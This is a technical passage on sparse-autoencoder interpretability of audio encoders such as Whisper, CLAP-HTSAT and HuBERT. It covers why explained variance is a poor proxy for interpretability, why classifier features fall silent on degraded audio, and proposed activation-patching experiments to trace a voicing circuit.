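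Across the layer transitions in the audit, the correlation between explained variance ($R^2$) and monosemanticity was .123, so one accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in the other. This may be partly because $R^2$ was close to 1 almost everywhere and so had little variation to correlate with anything. The weak correlation is still a good reason not to treat $R^2$ as a measure of interpretability. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) reached a similar conclusion using synthetic data with known features, where SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features.

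The zero for Whisper-S is harder to interpret because it depends on the classes used. *Where to Read a Frozen Audio Encoder* uses labels for everyday sounds, city sounds, music genres and emotions. If the audit used the same labels, it would have missed even a clean connection between two features for "m". Whisper learned to transcribe speech, so it makes more sense to look for its routes among phones than among dog barks or genres.

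### Stable vectors, silent features

On degraded recordings, Whisper-S's vectors kept their direction, but the SAE features that a classifier relied on became inactive. Whisper-S also had the largest drop in score of the seven encoders.

A score can fall even when the vectors barely change, because a small part of a vector can carry all the evidence for a class. Suppose an activation has length 10, and a feature contributes a component of length 1 at right angles to the rest. Removing that component leaves a vector whose cosine similarity with the original is $\sqrt{99}/10$, or about 0.995, even though a classifier that relies on the feature can no longer use it.

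The SAE could also be the cause. An SAE sets weak entries to zero, so a feature just above the cutoff can disappear after a small change in the activations, even if they keep most of the information. Testing a linear probe on the raw activations of the same degraded recordings would help separate the two explanations. If the probe's score fell as much, the encoder would be the likely cause.

In CLAP-HTSAT, about eight SAE features on average carried the evidence for a label, while the speech encoders spread it over larger sets of more polysemantic features. CLAP's training may explain the difference, because it matches sounds with written descriptions that often name the source. A test on phones might favour the speech encoders, but for everyday sounds CLAP-HTSAT looks like an easier place to start tracing a circuit, since eight features are few enough to test separately.

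### A first target: voiced and unvoiced sounds

Voicing would be a good first target in speech because it is well understood and distinguishes many pairs of phones, including "s" and "z", "f" and "v", and "p" and "b". A simple experiment would attach an "s" or a "z" of equal length to the same recording of "ip". The two words would then line up at every encoder position and differ only in the consonant. The experiment could measure the difference between Whisper's scores for "sip" and "zip".

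This contrast may be too easy, because vocal cord vibration is already visible in the low frequencies of the spectrogram. Whisper's convolution layers might separate the two sounds before the first attention layer. "Bus" and "buzz" would be more revealing, because English speakers also make the vowel longer before a voiced consonant. A researcher could put the same ambiguous consonant, halfway between "s" and "z", after a short vowel and after a long one, and start the shorter word later so that the consonants line up. If vowel length alone changed the transcript, some component would have to carry information from the vowel to the consonant or to the decoder.

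Activation patching could then identify candidate heads and MLPs. To test a connection between two of them, the researcher would replace only the input that the second receives from the first. The researcher would then run the sufficiency and necessity tests on new speakers, using random sets of components of the same size for comparison. A real voicing circuit should also affect the distinction between "rope" and "robe", but not the one between "cap" and "cat", which differ in where the mouth closes.

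HuBERT produces no text, so the same experiment would need a classifier, and the last layer may be the wrong place to attach it. *Listening at the Right Layer* reports that in about half of its tests, another layer of the audio encoder scores at least 10 points higher than the final one. Researchers should train the classifier on the intact encoder, freeze it, and search for a circuit that reproduces its answers, including the wrong ones. If they search for a circuit that gives correct answers instead, they can end up with a better classifier than the one they meant to explain.
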